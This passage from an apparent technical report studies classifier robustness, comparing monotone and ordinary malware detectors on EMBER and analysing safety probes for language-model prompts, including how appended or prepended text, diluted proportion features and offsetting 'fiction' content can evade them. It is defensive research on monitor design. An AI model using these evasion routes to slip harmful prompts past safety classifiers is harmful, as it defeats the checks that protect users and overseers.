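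The team compared monotone and ordinary classifiers on 40 features chosen by hand and on EMBER, a standard set with several thousand features. For each classifier, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that it had detected. The table gives the share of these programs that no attack got past the classifier.

| Classifier | AUROC, chosen features | Programs still detected | AUROC, EMBER | Programs still detected |
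|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.899 | 100% | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.690 | 100% | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.837 | 93.5% | 0.886 | 0% |

On the chosen features, monotonicity lowered the AUROC by 0.21 for the neural network and 0.16 for the trees. The test alone would not justify this loss, because the ordinary network also resisted every attack. But with no successes against 200 programs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the test did not cover other kinds of attack. Unlike the ordinary network, the monotone versions also have a proof of robustness.

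On EMBER, the monotone classifiers were less accurate and slightly easier to evade. Many EMBER features are proportions, which an adversary can lower by adding other content to the file. If 50 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values lowers the proportion from 50% to 25%. The proof does not apply here because it assumes that adding content never lowers a feature's value.

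The nearest-neighbour results are the most relevant to comparison-based detectors, because this classifier labels a program by the examples closest to it. The attacks got every program past it when it used EMBER features, but succeeded only 6.5% of the time when it used the hand-picked features. The choice of features mattered more than whether the rule used comparisons.

A designer can also learn suitable features from examples of attacks. An adversary who swaps one system call for an equivalent one can lower the count of either call, but their combined count stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to find such combinations before applying a monotone classifier. The resulting classifier had an AUROC of 0.930 and resisted attacks on 96% of programs. Removing every feature that the example attacks could lower and using ordinary boosted trees worked better, with an AUROC of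 0.938 and no successful attacks. Both methods learned from 1,033 altered programs, so neither guarantees resistance to new kinds of change.

#### A limited guarantee for text

Some safety probes have a similar property, though nobody designed it as a guarantee. In a standard language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. One probe by Kramár and colleagues computes several values for each token, takes the maximum of each value over the prompt and adds up the maxima to get a score. If an adversary appends harmless text and the original tokens stay the same, their values don't change, so the score can't fall except through rounding noise.

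The guarantee doesn't cover text placed in front of the request, which changes every later activation, or rewording of the request itself. It also leads to more false alarms on long harmless prompts, because later context can't lower the score once it has risen.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also be too stable. Changing "my" to "her" in "How do I get into my email account without the password?" turns a routine request into a probable attempt to break into someone else's account. A classifier that gives both questions the same verdict is wrong about one of them, but a test that counts only unwanted flips would score the unchanged verdict as a success.

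Accuracy limits how robust a classifier can be. If a classifier correctly labels two inputs that have different labels and are a distance D apart, its verdict must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The distances from the two inputs to their nearest changes of verdict therefore add up to at most D. In the experiment with handwritten digits, an image was on average 0.72 away from the nearest image of the other digit. Splitting this distance equally would put each image 0.36 from a change of verdict. The most robust classifier in the experiment had an estimated average distance of 0.32, so there was probably little room left for improvement. An average far above 0.36 would suggest either a weak attack or a classifier that ignores real differences between the digits.

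Comparison rules are prone to this failure because, as shown earlier, they can't separate two inputs whose features have the same order. In the line example, an image looks blank after its contrast is reduced by a factor of a thousand, but the two diagonal comparisons still classify the line as vertical. If a safety classifier flags prompts in which a feature for weapons exceeds a feature for fiction, an adversary could evade it by adding fiction whenever they add detail about weapons.

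MTK has a similar blind spot. At any layer, it gives the same value, 5.5, to every prompt whose ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, however far away they are. A prompt unlike anything in the reference set can therefore get the same value as an ordinary harmless prompt if it is slightly closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. Also checking the distance to the nearest example could catch such prompts, but the detector would no longer be invariant to scale.

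Monotone detectors can raise false alarms because added text can never lower their score. An added sentence may make a suspicious request legitimate, for instance by explaining that a quoted phishing message is for a training course and asking how staff can recognise it, but the classifier can't take this into account. The designer may accept the false alarm, since an adversary could write the same sentence.

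To measure excessive invariance, a tester needs pairs of prompts in which a small edit changes the correct label, and should count how often the classifier labels both prompts correctly. Suppose classifier A changes its verdict on 1% of rewordings that leave the correct label unchanged, and classifier B on 3%, but A labels both prompts correctly in 40% of the edited pairs and B in 85%. A team that tested only for stability would choose A, even though A mislabels at least one prompt in 60% of the pairs.
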